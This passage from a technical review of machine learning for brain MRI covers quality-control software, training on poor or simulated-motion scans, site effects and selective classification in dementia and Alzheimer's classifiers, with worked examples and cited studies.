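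Hoffstaedter and colleagues concluded that researchers need stricter quality control for group comparisons than for classification, where a larger sample may help more than cleaner scans. Their data support this only for mild differences in quality. Even the low-quality samples averaged about 2.5 on the six-point scale, which counts as good to satisfactory, and very few scans were bad. The low- and high-quality samples also shared some people, especially in the larger version, which would make their results more alike.

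Classifying sex was also easier to set up than diagnosis, because everyone was healthy and a person's sex is recorded far more reliably than a disease such as dementia. The team did not train on some collections and test on another, so the results do not cover unfamiliar scanners. They also do not cover hospitals where a classifier could use poor scan quality to predict the diagnosis.

### Changing the training data and the test separately

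Hoffstaedter and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on scans of similar quality, so their design cannot separate a better classifier from an easier test. That requires training one classifier on all scans and another on good scans only, then testing both on good and poor scans. The following accuracies are invented:

| Training data | Good test scans | Poor test scans | All test scans (80% good) |
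|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 88% | 76% | 85.6% |
| Good scans only | 90% | 65% | 85.0% |

A team that compared accuracy before and after excluding poor scans would see it rise from 85.6% to 90%. Almost half of that rise comes from cleaner training data and the rest from testing on easier scans. However, the cleaner training data slightly reduced accuracy for a hospital that runs the classifier on every scan. A fair experiment would also need training sets of the same size, since excluding scans leaves less data to learn from.

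No published diagnostic study appears to have varied exclusion in this way. The accuracy of Vidya and colleagues' autism network rose from 91% to 98.2% when they excluded high-movement scans, and they suggest this was because the network reconstructed those scans poorly. But if their unfiltered data covered the whole collection of 1,112 people, a classifier that was right about 98.2% of the people kept and 63% of those excluded would show the same rise without changing.

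Some studies have varied the quality of either the training scans or the test scans, but not both. In *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, Krag, Müller and colleagues (2025) ran one commercial program on scans of 775 people with a suspected stroke at a Danish hospital. The program was already trained, so only the quality of the test scans varied. Two readers agreed that 57 scans showed movement.

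| Program's accuracy | No movement (718 scans) | Movement (57 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 88.2% | 66.7% |
| Stroke from a blocked artery | 88.6% | 84.2% |
| Tumour or other mass | 87.3% | 84.2% |

The fall in accuracy was statistically significant only for bleeding. It came mostly from false alarms. Among people without bleeding, the program raised a false alarm in 12% of those who stayed still and 33% of those who moved. Only 12 people had a bleed, and three of them moved, which is too few to show reliably how often movement makes the program miss one. Movement affected the original radiology reports less, and their accuracy for bleeding fell from 99.7% to 93.0%.

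Movement may not have caused the whole difference. Patients who moved were 78 years old on average, compared with 67 for the others, and the program is designed for people aged 15 to 75. Readers also judged movement inconsistently, with individual readers reporting it in 11% to 25% of scans. The program was still significantly less accurate at detecting bleeding in scans with movement when Krag and colleagues counted every scan in which either reader saw it.

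The program was much less accurate for people who moved during the scan, but excluding the 57 scans would have raised its overall accuracy for bleeding only from 86.6% to 88.2%. Krag and colleagues found no comparable earlier study, because accuracy studies usually exclude scans with severe artefacts.

### Adding poor scans to training

In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained a network, Neuro-JEPA, on 1.55 million hospital scans without diagnoses. The network learned to predict the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. The team then adapted it to tasks such as detecting dementia and bleeding.

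One experiment compared a version of the network trained on 30% of the scans with another trained on the same scans plus 25,000 that quality control had rejected. The rejected scans made up about 5% of the data, but adding them lowered average performance on tasks from three health systems. More training data had otherwise improved the network, so the harm from the rejected scans outweighed the benefit of having more data.

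This is good evidence for removing ruined images from this stage of training. Many of the rejected scans had severe noise or were missing part or nearly all of the brain, and a network learns little from predicting tissue that isn't there. The result does not extend to mildly blurred scans. If the test scans had passed the same filter, the result also does not show whether training on the poor scans would have helped the network with poor scans in a hospital. The filter rejected images that matched a standard brain template badly, so it may have removed some scans of brains distorted by large tumours along with the faulty images.

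Truzman, Lambon Ralph and Halai (2026), in *Automated Lesion Segmentation of Stroke MRI Using nnU-Net*, trained networks to outline old strokes and concluded that networks trained on good scans also work on poor ones, but not the reverse. They measured success by the Dice score, the overlap between the network's outline and an expert's, where 1 is perfect. A network trained on a large mixed collection called ATLAS scored a median of 0.77 on two other collections. One trained on ARC, whose scans were worse on several measures of quality, scored 0.002.

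The collections differed in much more than quality. ATLAS had 655 people from 33 research cohorts, while ARC had 228 people, all with damage on the left side of the brain and all scanned on one make of scanner. Truzman and colleagues showed that the side of the damage probably did not cause the failure, because a network trained only on left-sided strokes from ATLAS still scored 0.74. But they acknowledge that they did not directly test the effect of low-quality training data. A score of 0.002 is a near-total failure, which also seems too large for a moderate difference in quality to explain alone.

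### Simulated movement

Researchers could test the effect of quality more cleanly by adding artificial movement to good scans, because the people and their diagnoses would stay the same. The method alters k-space, the scanner's table of spatial frequencies. If the head shifts by a distance Δ, the entry at frequency k changes as follows:

new entry = old entry × e^(−2πikΔ)

The shift changes each entry's phase (the position of the corresponding wave) but not its size. A program can simulate head movement partway through a scan by converting a finished scan back to k-space, applying different shifts to different lines, and converting the result into an image, which then shows ghosting or blur.

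*FRNET* (2019) describes a network that removes the skull from infant scans, trained partly on images with random phase changes of this kind. Training with this simulated movement made the network more reliable on scans with and without artefacts. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) also mentions that simulated movement can help networks generalise, for example when outlining anatomy. No comparable experiment for diagnosis appears to have been published.

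Other kinds of altered training images have brought small gains in diagnosis. *Assistive tools for classifying neurological disorders using fMRI and deep learning* describes an autism classifier trained on scans that were flipped, rotated, stretched and brightened, but not altered to imitate movement. The changes improved accuracy by 0.6 to 2.9%, depending on the method, but the classifier still reached only about 62 to 66% on 1,112 people.

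Training on simulated blur may also help skull removal more than diagnosis. The edge of the brain usually remains visible in a blurred scan, but blur can erase the slight thinning of the cortex that distinguishes a patient from a control. Training on blurred images cannot restore that information, though it could teach a network to rely on larger structures that remain visible. Developers would need to simulate the same range of movement in scans of patients and controls, or the simulated movement would itself become a cue to the diagnosis.

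## Quality-control software at unfamiliar sites

A program that separates good scans from bad ones is itself a classifier. Its developers train it on images that people have graded, and users then apply it to images from other scanners and patients. Site effects can make it reject good scans or accept bad ones, and either error changes the data used to train or test a diagnostic classifier.

### How MRIQC works

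Researchers often use MRIQC, a free program developed mainly at Stanford University, as the benchmark for other quality-control software. The program first separates the head from the background and outlines the grey matter, white matter and fluid, then calculates 64 numbers (Esteban, Birman and colleagues, 2017, *MRIQC*). Some describe the image, such as the ratio of signal to noise, the amount of blur, and stray brightness in the air around the head, where ghost images appear. Others depend on the brain itself, such as the share of its volume that is fluid and how closely its tissues overlap with those of a standard brain.

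The training data were 1,102 scans from 17 sites in ABIDE, a collection of scans of autistic people and controls. Two experts watched a 20-second animation of each scan's slices and rated the scan "accept", "doubtful" or "exclude". The team counted doubtful scans as acceptable, which left 31% rated "exclude".

A random forest then learned to predict these labels from the measurements. It consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the blur exceeds some value. The forest gives each scan a score between 0 and 1, and by default MRIQC excludes scans that score 0.5 or more.

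To reduce site effects, the team subtracted each site's median from its measurements and divided by their spread. They also dropped measurements that made the site too easy to identify. The first step compares each scan with others from the same site, so a noisy scan would look normal at a hospital where nearly all scans were noisy.

### The test at two new centres

Esteban and colleagues tested MRIQC on 265 scans from two centres that had contributed no training data. It was 76% accurate, but accepting every scan would have been 72% accurate. It flagged only 21 of the 75 bad scans and wrongly rejected 10 of the 190 acceptable ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 61%.

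About 18% of the test images had a ghosting artefact that appeared nowhere in the training data. Removing those images made the test easier, so the same program's accuracy rose to 87% and the share of bad scans it caught rose from 28% to 46%. The team adds that many other sites probably have their own unusual artefacts.

A test on unseen sites within ABIDE had predicted the result well. When the team left out one site at a time, accuracy averaged about 76% and varied widely between sites. An ordinary split that mixed sites had given about 84%, so the forest had partly fitted the training sites despite the steps meant to prevent this.

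### One threshold for every scanner

More varied training data helped. Reguig, Chupin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning brain MRI quality control*, retrained MRIQC's random forest on French scans. Two of their training sets had 2,189 scans each, one from three scanners and the other from 60 sites. On ABIDE, the classifier trained on the three-scanner set had an AUC of 0.77, and the one trained on the 60-site set had an AUC of 0.82. The number of sites may not explain the whole gain, because the 60-site set also covered more studies and so a wider mix of patients.

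These figures come from versions without MRIQC's adjustments for site. With the adjustments, the AUC of the 60-site version on ABIDE fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Reguig and colleagues suggest that the adjustments may have removed useful information about quality.

Choosing the threshold was a bigger practical problem. For the version trained on ABIDE, the threshold that best separated good scans from bad ranged from 0.25 at one French site to 0.8 at another. The default of 0.5 would let through many bad scans at the first site and reject many good ones at the second. Training on the French data narrowed the range to between 0.2 and 0.6. A hospital can't find its own best threshold without grading some of its scans by eye.

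### Older brains

Using MRIQC to study dementia also introduces a population shift, because half the people in its training data were under 15. Brain shrinkage enlarges the fluid-filled ventricles and changes several of MRIQC's measurements, even when the image is sharp.

*Scalable quality control on processing of large diffusion-weighted and structural magnetic resonance imaging datasets* (2025) reports that an MRIQC classifier rejected five of 1,560 scans from a study of middle-aged adults, many of whom had a parent with Alzheimer's disease. A human rater had accepted four of the five, and all four showed features typical of ageing, such as large ventricles. Four scans are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that the classifier can mistake signs of ageing for poor scan quality.

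In *Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets*, Bhalerao, Gillis and colleagues (2025) built a classifier to assess the quality of older people's scans. They used 2,438 scans from ADNI, an Oxford memory clinic, a Parkinson's study and a study of British civil servants. The average age was 71, and human raters had rejected 7% of the scans. MRIQC's ratings agreed poorly with the human ratings (kappa 0.30). The new classifier combined MRIQC's measurements with those of another program, CAT12, and the researchers trained it on equal numbers of good and bad scans.

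On held-out scans from the same sites, its balanced accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 71.6% for MRIQC. The 87.7% is slightly inflated because the team chose the number of measurements that worked best on those test scans. The average across every number of measurements they tried was 85.2%.

When the team left out one site at a time, the classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 78.2%. Even this test was easier than a new hospital would be. Seven of the 11 "sites" were groups of ADNI scanners, each group sharing a manufacturer and field strength. When one of these was left out, the training data still included six similar groups graded by the same laboratory. The team had also chosen the classifier's settings using data from every site, including the one left out.

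A harder test used scans of healthy volunteers, aged 30 on average, who first lay still and then moved on purpose. The classifier's balanced accuracy fell to 55.9%, below that of MRIQC (62.2%) and CAT12 (80.5%). It detected 75% of the bad scans but accepted just over a third of the good ones. After the team added six of the new scans (about 1% of them) to the training data, balanced accuracy rose to 88.5%.

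The classifier can't have learned much about movement from only six scans. They more probably corrected a cutoff that was too strict for this collection. A difference in standards may also have caused part of the original failure, since the volunteers' scans counted as bad only if they were unusable for clinical diagnosis. The result is encouraging for hospitals, which could easily grade a few scans, but deliberate movement may be easier to recognise than the faults in ordinary scans.

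### Whether dementia makes QC less accurate

Bhalerao and colleagues' classifier did about equally well on all patients (86.8%) and all controls (88.3%). Within ADNI, however, its balanced accuracy was 69.2% for people with dementia and 95.8% for people with normal cognition.

That gap is weak evidence of a problem, because each group had only two bad scans in the test set, and missing one lowers balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points. The dementia figure most likely means the classifier caught one of the two bad scans and accepted 23 of the 26 good ones. If it had caught both, the figure would have been 94.2%. On this reading, it wrongly rejected 12% of good scans from people with dementia and 8% from controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

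In the Parkinson's study the pattern was reversed, with 64.3% for controls and over 85% for patients. Bhalerao and colleagues warn that the small and unequal numbers make it difficult to compare diagnoses fairly. A fair comparison would require much larger collections of poor scans from patients, and they urge researchers to share such scans instead of discarding them.

### Routine hospital scans

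MRIQC's approach is also weak in hospitals because many of its measurements depend on outlines of the brain's tissues, and outlining tends to fail on the scans that most need checking. Loizillon, Bottani and colleagues (2024), in *Automated MRI Quality Assessment of Brain T1-weighted MRI in Clinical Data Warehouses*, tested a standard outlining program on routine scans from the 39 Paris hospitals. The program failed on 2 of 50 scans with good contrast, 12 of 50 with very poor contrast and 7 of 16 with severe noise.

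The Paris team therefore trained neural networks that need no such outlines. They simulated movement, noise or poor contrast in 1,222 clean research scans and trained a separate network to detect each fault. They then retrained the networks' final layers on 3,660 hospital scans that people had graded, and combined the networks' outputs into an overall grade.

Balanced accuracy was 87% for separating bad scans from the rest and 79% for separating medium scans from good ones. The team's earlier network, trained only on hospital scans, reached 84% and 74%. Training first on simulated faults helped most with severe movement, where balanced accuracy rose from 74% to 82%. Balanced accuracy for severe movement had been 100% on the simulated scans, so real movement is harder to recognise.

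The 385 test scans were a random sample from the same hospitals as the training scans. The results therefore show how well the software could sort the rest of the Paris archive, but not how well it would work at a hospital outside that archive.

### Measurements or neural networks

Neural networks run faster than MRIQC, but they are also unreliable at new sites. In *Quality assessment of brain structural MR images*, Kaur, Thornton and colleagues (2026) compared MRIQC with a neural network on ABIDE, leaving out each of the 17 sites in turn. The two methods' balanced accuracies were within 10 percentage points of each other at 11 sites. MRIQC was clearly better at four sites and the network at two. Each method beat chance at only 12 sites.

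Two other recent programs differ greatly in how well they work at new sites. Bakhale and Sao (2026), in *Attention-Gated Convolutional Networks for Scanner-Agnostic Quality Assessment*, trained a network on the deliberate-movement scans and tested it on 200 scans from ABIDE. Its attention mechanism, which gives more weight to some image features than others, was meant to make the network ignore site differences. Without this mechanism, the network was more accurate on ABIDE (79.5% compared with 75.5%) but caught fewer bad scans. Nithianandam, Kaur and Sao (2026), in *Interpretable Motion Artificat Detection in structural Brain MRI*, used a much simpler description of the image, based on how sharply brightness changes from point to point. Their program lost far less accuracy at new sites.

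| Program | Familiar sites | Unfamiliar sites | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRIQC, Esteban and colleagues | 84% | 76% | Accuracy |
| Combined measurements, Bhalerao and colleagues | 87.7% | 78.2% | Balanced accuracy |
| MRIQC, Kaur and colleagues | 82% | 76% at the best site | Balanced accuracy |
| Neural network, Kaur and colleagues | 76% | 69% at the best site | Balanced accuracy |
| Attention network, Bakhale and Sao | 99.2% | 75.5% | Accuracy |
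| Brightness changes, Nithianandam and colleagues | 94.3% | 89% | Accuracy |

The rows use different scans and labels, so they can't rank the programs, but accuracy fell at unfamiliar sites in every one.

Programs with similar overall accuracy can also differ in whether they more often reject good scans or accept bad ones. In *BrainQCNet*, Garcia, Dosenbach and Kelly (2024) tested a neural network on 2,141 scans from the ABCD study. It correctly classified 82% of the good scans and 91% of the bad ones. MRIQC, which they ran on 410 of the scans, correctly classified 90% of the good ones and 76% of the bad ones. A researcher who switched from MRIQC to the network would lose more good scans and keep fewer bad ones.

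### When experts disagree

As with AVRA's atrophy scores, disagreement between raters limits how accurate QC software can appear. Two experts labelled ABIDE for MRIQC, and on the 100 scans they both rated, their kappa was 0.39 with three grades and 0.51 with two. In an earlier study that Reguig and colleagues cite, five trained raters graded 80 scans, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.72.

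A kappa of 0.51 means that if each expert rejects 31% of scans, the two agree on about 79% of all scans. Of the scans that one expert rejects, the other also rejects about 66%. MRIQC's 76% accuracy at the new centres is close to the experts' 79% agreement, but it caught only 28% of the bad scans there, so disagreement between experts can't explain most of its misses.

The Paris software came closer to matching its raters. Against the final grades, the raters averaged a balanced accuracy of 92% for bad scans and 88% for medium ones, compared with 87% and 79% for the software. The comparison favours the raters, because the final grades were based on their own grades. Both were less accurate on moderate movement, at 73% for the raters and 64% for the software.

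Experts also differ in how strict they are. Esteban and colleagues used labels that reject 31% of the ABIDE scans, while Reguig and colleagues used a set that rejects 14%. Garcia and colleagues found at least a slight artefact in 42% of the 980 ABIDE scans they graded.

The choice of labels can even change which program seems better. Kaur and colleagues found that, on familiar sites, MRIQC beat the neural network by 82% to 76% with the MRIQC team's labels, but the network won by 86% to 75% with the labels supplied with ABIDE. A QC program's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless its developers say what counted as a bad scan.

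### Rejecting more patients than controls

At the Oxford memory clinic, MRIQC rejected 20% of scans and human raters rejected 10%, so the raters accepted at least half of the scans that MRIQC rejected. Among the civil servants, who were mostly healthy, MRIQC and the raters rejected similar shares. If a diagnostic study took its patients from the clinic and its controls from the civil servants, MRIQC could remove many more good scans from patients than from controls.

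Consider a hypothetical study, with made-up numbers, of 500 dementia patients and 500 controls whose scans are all good enough to use. The QC program wrongly rejects the scans of 30% of people with large ventricles and 5% of everyone else. The dementia classifier also responds to large ventricles, so it detects most patients who have them but mislabels half of the controls with large ventricles as having dementia.

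| | Patients, large ventricles | Other patients | Controls, large ventricles | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 300 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Correctly classified | 270 | 80 | 50 | 380 |
| Scans left after QC | 210 | 190 | 70 | 380 |
| Correctly classified after QC | 189 | 76 | 35 | 361 |

The QC program removes 20% of patients and 10% of controls. The classifier's measured sensitivity falls from 70% to 66%, because many of the removed patients were easy to recognise. Its specificity rises from 86% to 88%, because it would have mislabelled many of the removed controls. Balanced accuracy barely changes, from 78% to 77%, so neither shift is visible in it. At a hospital where the QC program did not wrongly remove such scans, the same classifier would seem better at detecting dementia and worse at recognising healthy people.

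When few scans are bad, good scans make up a larger share of those a QC program rejects. For example, a program might classify 80% of good scans and 80% of bad ones correctly. In 1,000 scans with 70 bad ones, as in Bhalerao and colleagues' data, it would reject 56 bad scans and 186 good ones. If 400 were bad, roughly the share in Paris, it would reject 320 bad scans and 120 good ones.

Bhalerao and colleagues accept that their classifier rejects some good scans and recommend that a person inspect every scan it flags. In the dementia example, that would mean looking at 150 scans instead of 1,000, and it would restore the full test set. Finding bad scans that the software had accepted would also require checking a sample of the accepted scans.

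## Classifiers that decline uncertain scans

Quality-control software rejects a scan because of how the image looks. A diagnostic classifier can also decline to classify a scan because its score is too close to the borderline, which researchers call abstention or selective classification. A patient whose scan is declined still needs a diagnosis, so an evaluator has to count declined scans alongside right and wrong answers.

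### Alzheimer's detection at Mass General Brigham

In *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, Leming, Das and Im (2023) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease using 17,076 routine scans, all from Massachusetts General Hospital and dated before 2019. The 18,914 test scans came from the same hospital in later years, from Brigham and Women's Hospital, and from other hospitals.

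The team counted people as having Alzheimer's if their records showed a prescription for one of four dementia drugs or a diagnostic code for the disease. They excluded people with brain tumours, strokes or head injuries. The paper gives the diagnostic code as G35, which is the code for multiple sclerosis. Alzheimer's is G30, so this is probably a misprint.

Their network, MUCRAN, has two parts. An encoder turns each scan into 1,024 features, and a regressor uses these to predict the diagnosis and 11 possible confounders. Seven of the confounders describe the patient, such as age, sex and religion, and four describe the scan, such as its repetition time (the interval between radio pulses). Training alternated between two steps:

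- The team froze the regressor and adjusted the encoder so that the regressor would give the right diagnosis but the same fixed answer for every confounder, whatever the true value.
- They then adjusted the regressor to predict the diagnosis and the true confounders as well as it could from the new features.

The encoder thus learned to hide the confounders while keeping the information about disease. After training, the AUC for predicting each confounder was close to 0.5, whereas an ordinary network could predict age, sex and several scanner settings very well. MUCRAN's own regressor could therefore no longer predict the confounders, but a stricter test would train a new layer on the frozen features, as Souza and colleagues did with their Parkinson's network.

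To measure uncertainty, the team trained ten such networks independently and averaged their probabilities for each scan. The ensemble answered only if the average for the more likely diagnosis was at least 90%. For example, if nine networks give a 95% probability of Alzheimer's and the tenth gives 30%, the average is 88.5% and the ensemble declines. It would also decline if all ten gave 80%, so the networks don't have to disagree for a scan to be declined.

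Leming and colleagues describe the 0.9 threshold as "arbitrarily chosen" to balance accuracy against the number of scans classified. They do not report choosing it on separate data. If they chose it after seeing the test results, accuracy at a new hospital could be lower than reported.

The table compares MUCRAN with a baseline, an ensemble of the same design trained only to predict the diagnosis. The age-matched sample contains people over 55, half of them Alzheimer's patients. The accuracy on declined scans is calculated from the other figures.

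| | Scans answered | Accuracy on answered scans | Accuracy on declined scans | Accuracy on all scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, MUCRAN | 5,564 of 18,914 (29.4%) | 90.2% | 67% | 73.6% |
| All patients, baseline | 8,979 of 18,914 (47.5%) | 85.8% | 63% | 74.0% |
| Age-matched, MUCRAN | 706 of 3,948 (17.9%) | 79.2% | 53% | 57.9% |
| Age-matched, baseline | 1,238 of 3,948 (31.4%) | 68.4% | 53% | 57.9% |

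Hiding the confounders did not make the network more accurate on the full test set. MUCRAN did better than the baseline only on the scans it classified, and it classified far fewer. Across all patients, it classified 27% of scans correctly, compared with 41% for the baseline, although the baseline also made more than twice as many errors.

The difference in coverage could explain most of MUCRAN's advantage in the age-matched sample. To match the baseline's coverage, MUCRAN would have to classify another 532 scans. If it classified those at its average accuracy for declined scans, 53%, its overall accuracy would fall from 79.2% to 68.1%, almost the same as the baseline's. Its accuracy would probably be somewhat higher than that, because the added scans would be the ones closest to its cutoff for declining. Risk–coverage curves for both ensembles would show how much of the advantage remains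 at equal coverage.

Age probably accounts for part of the 90.2%. The Alzheimer's patients in the full test set were older than the other people, and a young person's scan is easy to classify as free of the disease. In the age-matched sample, where age could not help, MUCRAN was only slightly better than guessing on the scans it declined. That supports declining them, but it also means the ensemble was of little use for four out of five people in that sample.

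### Which scans the ensemble declined

The numbers that Leming and colleagues give for each test set show that MUCRAN's coverage varied widely.

| Source of scans | Coverage, all patients | Coverage, age-matched |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General, from 2019 | 37% | 42% |
| Brigham and Women's, before 2019 | 28% | 16% |
| Brigham and Women's, from 2019 | 24% | 11% |
| Other hospitals, before 2019 | 33% | 21% |
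| Other hospitals, from 2019 | 42% | 15% |

In the age-matched sample, MUCRAN classified at least twice as large a share of scans from the hospital that supplied its training data as from anywhere else. Unfamiliar scanners may be the reason, but the patients may also have differed. The year of the scan had no consistent effect. Leming and colleagues say that the older sets contain more low-quality images, yet MUCRAN classified a slightly larger share of the older scans from Brigham and Women's.

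Low coverage also makes the best results uncertain. MUCRAN declined 262 recent age-matched scans from Brigham and Women's and classified 28 of the other 31 correctly, an accuracy of 90.3% (95% confidence interval about 74% to 98%). Its 81.0% accuracy on recent scans from other hospitals comes from 17 correct answers out of 21.

The study does not report coverage by scanner model or by diagnosis. Coverage by diagnosis matters more, because the age-matched sample was balanced before the ensemble declined scans but may not have been afterwards. If most of the 706 answered scans came from people without Alzheimer's, MUCRAN could reach 79.2% accuracy while missing many patients with the disease.

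### Predicting dementia from Scottish scans

The University of Dundee study *Predicting future dementia from routine clinical MRI and linked healthcare data*, published in May 2026, used a simpler measure of confidence. The team used a support vector machine as the classifier and measured its confidence by a scan's distance from the boundary between the two groups. They declined scans that lay too close to the boundary.

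The task was harder than detecting existing disease, because the patients were scanned one to six years before diagnosis. On all 518 people, accuracy was 66.8%, with an AUC of 0.71, a sensitivity of 58.3% and a specificity of 75.3%. Accuracy was about 80% on the 35% of scans where the classifier was most confident, so it was about 60% on the rest.

These results come from five-fold cross-validation with no hospital or scanner held out, so the 80% is an estimate for new patients from the same hospitals. It is probably slightly optimistic, because the team tried 21 confidence thresholds on the test results. They described this part of the work as exploratory.

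The team found 495 people with dementia who had a suitable type of scan, but included only 259 of them in the 518 after checking the timing and removing scans with artefacts or lesions. If the classifier gave a confident answer for 35% of those 259, that is only about 18% of the original 495.

At strict thresholds, sensitivity reached 100%, but only among the people for whom the classifier gave an answer. For example, if it answered for 20 of 259 future dementia patients and was right about all 20, its sensitivity would be 100% even though it had detected only 8% of the 259. Specificity fell at these thresholds, which suggests that the classifier's most confident answers were mostly predictions of dementia.

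### Poor images and uncertain answers

Checking image quality and checking the classifier's confidence can exclude different scans. Quality-control software may reject a blurred scan that still shows severe shrinkage, even though the classifier would diagnose it correctly with high confidence. A sharp scan of someone with very mild shrinkage may pass every quality check but still get a low-confidence prediction.

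The reason a classifier declines a scan also affects what the hospital should do next. Repeating the scan can help if the patient moved, but will not help if the patient's anatomy is borderline. A patient with borderline anatomy needs a different kind of test, or another scan after enough time for the disease to progress. If the system reports only "no answer", the doctor has to work out which reason applies.

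*Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer’s disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that combines brain measurements with information such as age, genes and cognitive scores, and accepts records with some of these missing. The more important the missing information usually is, the more the method raises its stated uncertainty. A hospital could in principle treat a ruined scan as missing and still get an answer, though a less certain one. The study did not test this with poor scans.

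### Confident errors on an unfamiliar scanner

An unfamiliar scanner can push every network's output in the same direction, so the average probability may not move towards 0.5 on scans unlike the training data. Leming and colleagues expected that it would, because they thought the outputs would be "essentially random".

Suppose a classifier uses only the volume of the left hippocampus, v, in millilitres:

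probability of disease = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (3.0 − v)))

A healthy person's hippocampus measures 3.05 ml on the kind of scanner used in training. The classifier calculates a 38% probability of disease, and because 62% confidence in "healthy" is too low, it declines to classify the scan. Another scanner measures the same hippocampus as 2.76 ml. The difference of 0.29 ml equals the largest gap between average volumes in the four-scanner experiment by Seehafer and colleagues. The probability of disease rises to 92%, and the classifier wrongly labels the person as diseased with high confidence.

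The formula contains no information about which volumes or scanners appeared in training. It treats a small volume as strong evidence of disease whether shrinkage or the scanner caused it. Ten networks trained on the same scans would probably all learn that a small hippocampus means disease, so they would make the same error. Similarly, combining five networks in AVRA, the atrophy-rating network, barely improved its agreement with the radiologist at the Philips centre, which suggests that the five made many of the same mistakes.

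Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues tested whether predicted probabilities remain reliable in new cohorts. They trained seven models on the ADNI cohort and applied them unchanged to two others. In the Australian cohort AIBL, which recruits people in a similar way to ADNI, AUC stayed above 0.90. In OASIS-3, an American cohort with more healthy people and fewer patients, AUC was between 0.69 and 0.72. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, also worsened in OASIS-3 for every model.

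A 0.9 threshold may therefore correspond to different levels of accuracy in two cohorts. Part of the change could come from the smaller share of patients, which alters how often a given score is correct even if the scanners are identical. The team also measured how much excluding uncertain predictions improved accuracy, but used validation data from ADNI, where the probabilities were more reliable.

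A hospital can check the confidence scores by running the classifier on some of its own scans with known diagnoses. If the classifier is right on only 75% of the scans to which it gives 90% confidence, the hospital needs to recalibrate the scores or choose another threshold. Software that compares each image with the training data could also help by flagging unfamiliar scans, even when the classifier's confidence is high.

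### Groups that gain less from abstention

Declining uncertain cases can leave some groups worse off, even if it raises average accuracy. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. None contained brain scans, but one contained 156,848 chest X-rays labelled for fluid around the lung.

Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It will then do badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, the group most likely to be undiagnosed. As the network declined more X-rays, average accuracy rose, but accuracy in the worst group rose slightly and then fell. On a collection of photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell throughout. In a text task, declining half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and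 from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the classifier's confidence if it is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. With a confidence threshold t:

accuracy on answered cases = share with margin of at least t ÷ (share with margin of at least t + share with margin of −t or less)

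They proved that for many symmetrical distributions, including the bell curve, a stricter threshold raises accuracy if the classifier starts above 50% and lowers it if the classifier starts below 50%. The table shows three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 | Coverage with a threshold of 1 |
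|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last group, the classifier is wrong more often than right, and it is more confident in its errors than in its correct answers. This can happen when a classifier relies on a shortcut. For example, a dementia classifier that has learned to associate gadolinium with healthy brains may be confidently wrong about dementia patients who received gadolinium. Declining uncertain scans would remove some of the correct answers in this group and keep the most confident errors.

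The Dundee results contain a possible example. Stricter thresholds raised sensitivity for most patients, but for those diagnosed 3 to 3.5 years after the scan, sensitivity fell to zero at a threshold of 0.5. Few patients were left in each time interval at that threshold, so the drop could be due to chance.

Jones and colleagues tested whether the gaps came simply from declining cases by comparing the classifiers with a baseline that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across groups at random. The classifiers did worse than this baseline for the worst-performing group. The remedy that worked best was to reduce the gap before allowing any abstention, by training networks to minimise the error in whichever group had the highest. Declining cases then helped the worst-performing group in all five collections. Developers need to know each person's group during training,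 which for brain scans might be a combination of diagnosis and scanner.

Later work suggests that the problem is widespread but hard to predict. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that models are often least certain about people from under-represented groups, who therefore receive fewer answers. In *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, declining uncertain cases narrowed the gap between groups on some datasets and widened it on others. Declining cases at random had similarly mixed effects.

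*Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) proposes that the gap between groups should shrink as more of the uncertain predictions are removed. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) examines conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of possible answers that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. On hospital data, the standard method met its target overall but fell short for several clinically important groups. Existing corrections often produce larger sets, and in a two-way diagnosis, a set containing both "disease" and "no disease" amounts to declining the scan.

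### Unreadable scans in product tests

Companies usually need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell diagnostic software in the United States. The FDA publishes summaries of the companies' tests, but these may include little information about unreadable scans, as two examples show.

BrainSee, made by Darmiyan, estimates whether a person with memory problems will develop Alzheimer's dementia within five years. It combines brain volumes from an MRI scan with age, sex and cognitive scores. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, reports a sensitivity of 72.9% and a specificity of 96.3% in a test on 198 patients from 27 sites.

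The test included only scans that experts had judged to be good quality, with a clear difference between grey and white matter and no major artefacts. The summary does not give the number of patients this excluded, so a reader cannot calculate the range of possible accuracy across all patients. It reports that another 209 patients met the selection criteria but were left out because their outcome was unknown, mostly because they had not completed five years of follow-up.

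BrainSee gives a score from 0 to 100. In the test, a score above 50 counted as a prediction of dementia and a score below 50 as a prediction of no dementia. The instructions advise caution with scores near 50, and the FDA suggests that doctors may want to reassess such patients later. The published figures do not include how accurate BrainSee would be if doctors set those scores aside, or how many patients that would affect.

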